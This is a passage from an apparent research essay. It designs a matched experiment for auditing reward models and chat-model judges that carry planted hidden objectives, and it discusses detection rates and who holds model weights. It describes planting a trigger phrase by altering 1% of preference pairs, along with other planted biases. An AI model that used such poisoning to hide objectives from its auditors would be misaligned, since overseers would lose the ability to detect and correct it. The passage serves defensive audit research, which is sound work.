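Other researchers search for unknown biases in reward models without planting any. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, a language model repeatedly proposes and refines possible biases. The method recovered known biases and found that Skywork-V2-8B often favours responses with redundant spacing or hallucinated content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's preferences, using how scores change when responses are edited in both directions.

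Both methods work from the reward model's behaviour, so a blind audit of internals should have to beat them. The biases they found are real, but nobody knows how many they missed. A language model might well propose redundant spacing as a possible bias, but it would be very unlikely to propose the phrase "by the lamplighter's almanac".

### What a matched audit would need

To find out whether a reward model is easier to audit than a chat-model judge, researchers would have to make the two as similar as possible. They could start from one open chat model and one set of preference pairs, then train some copies of the model as reward models and others as judges that write reasons and then a verdict. To plant the hidden objective, they would alter the same pairs in the same way for both kinds of model, for instance by making the response with the lamplighter phrase the preferred one in 1% of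 the pairs. The clean controls would get the same training on unaltered pairs.

The two graders might not learn the rule equally well, and a rule is easier to find in a grader that has learned it well. Before the audit, the researchers should measure how often adding the phrase flips each grader's preference, and adjust the training until the rates match. They should also check that each grader's ordinary accuracy is the same as in the controls.

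*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested whether an auditing agent could recover demographic biases planted in medical models. The agent's success depended heavily on which bias was planted, and it did best on race and worst on age. Among the models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of the base model's chat quality revealed less about it ($\rho=-0.40$ for one of the interpretability tools). A crudely planted bias could therefore make a tool look better than it is. A matched audit needs several kinds of planted rule, such as a phrase, a style and a preference that applies only to one topic.

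Auditors would then fall into four groups. Two would audit reward models and two would audit judges, and in each case only one group could see the internals. All would have the same time and computing budget. Either every group or no group should have the training data, because in the Marks audit that data contained the answer. If $H$ is the share of planted rules that a group finds, the quantity of interest is

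$$\big(H_{\text{RM, inside}}-H_{\text{RM, outside}}\big)-\big(H_{\text{judge, inside}}-H_{\text{judge, outside}}\big).$$

A positive value would mean that access to internals helps more with reward models than with judges. Comparing only the two groups of auditors who have access to internals would mix that effect with the help auditors get from a judge's written reasons. The researchers should report that comparison too, since someone choosing between a reward model and a judge cares about the combined effect.

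Each auditor should be able to answer that a model is clean, and should otherwise submit one specific rule. The researchers would count hits on the planted models and false alarms on the clean ones. Suppose that one real grader in 20 has a hidden objective, and that auditors catch 80% of these but also flag 20% of clean graders. The chance that a flagged grader has a hidden objective is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.2}\approx 0.17.$$

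With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the chance would be about 0.68. AuditBench reports only hit rates, which aren't enough to tell these two situations apart.

The experiment would also have to be large. If success rates are near 50%, reliably detecting a value of 20 percentage points for the four-group comparison takes about 190 audits per group, or 760 in total. Human teams can't do that many, so agents would have to do most of the auditing. The researchers would also need dozens of separately trained graders, because repeated runs on one model don't count as independent tests of new rules.

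### Who holds the weights

Auditing a model's internals requires access to its weights. Anyone can download Skywork or ArmoRM, but the leading laboratories mostly don't publish their reward models. Outsiders usually can't even get scores from the unpublished models, so they also can't run searches that need only scores.

People outside the laboratories often have no access to the reward model, but they can use a commercial chat model as a judge. Although they can't read its activations, they can swap the order of the answers, change the answers' labels and read the reasons it gives.

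Laboratories could allow more auditing without releasing weights. Kane and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning services some companies already sell could support their test, since the auditor only needs to see how the fine-tuned model behaves. A laboratory could also let outside auditors submit texts to a reward model and receive scores. The auditors would have to work inside the laboratory or rely on its staff to split those scores along $w$, train an SAE or patch activations. Studying open reward models can improve the tools, but it can't uncover a rule that came from a laboratory's private preference data.
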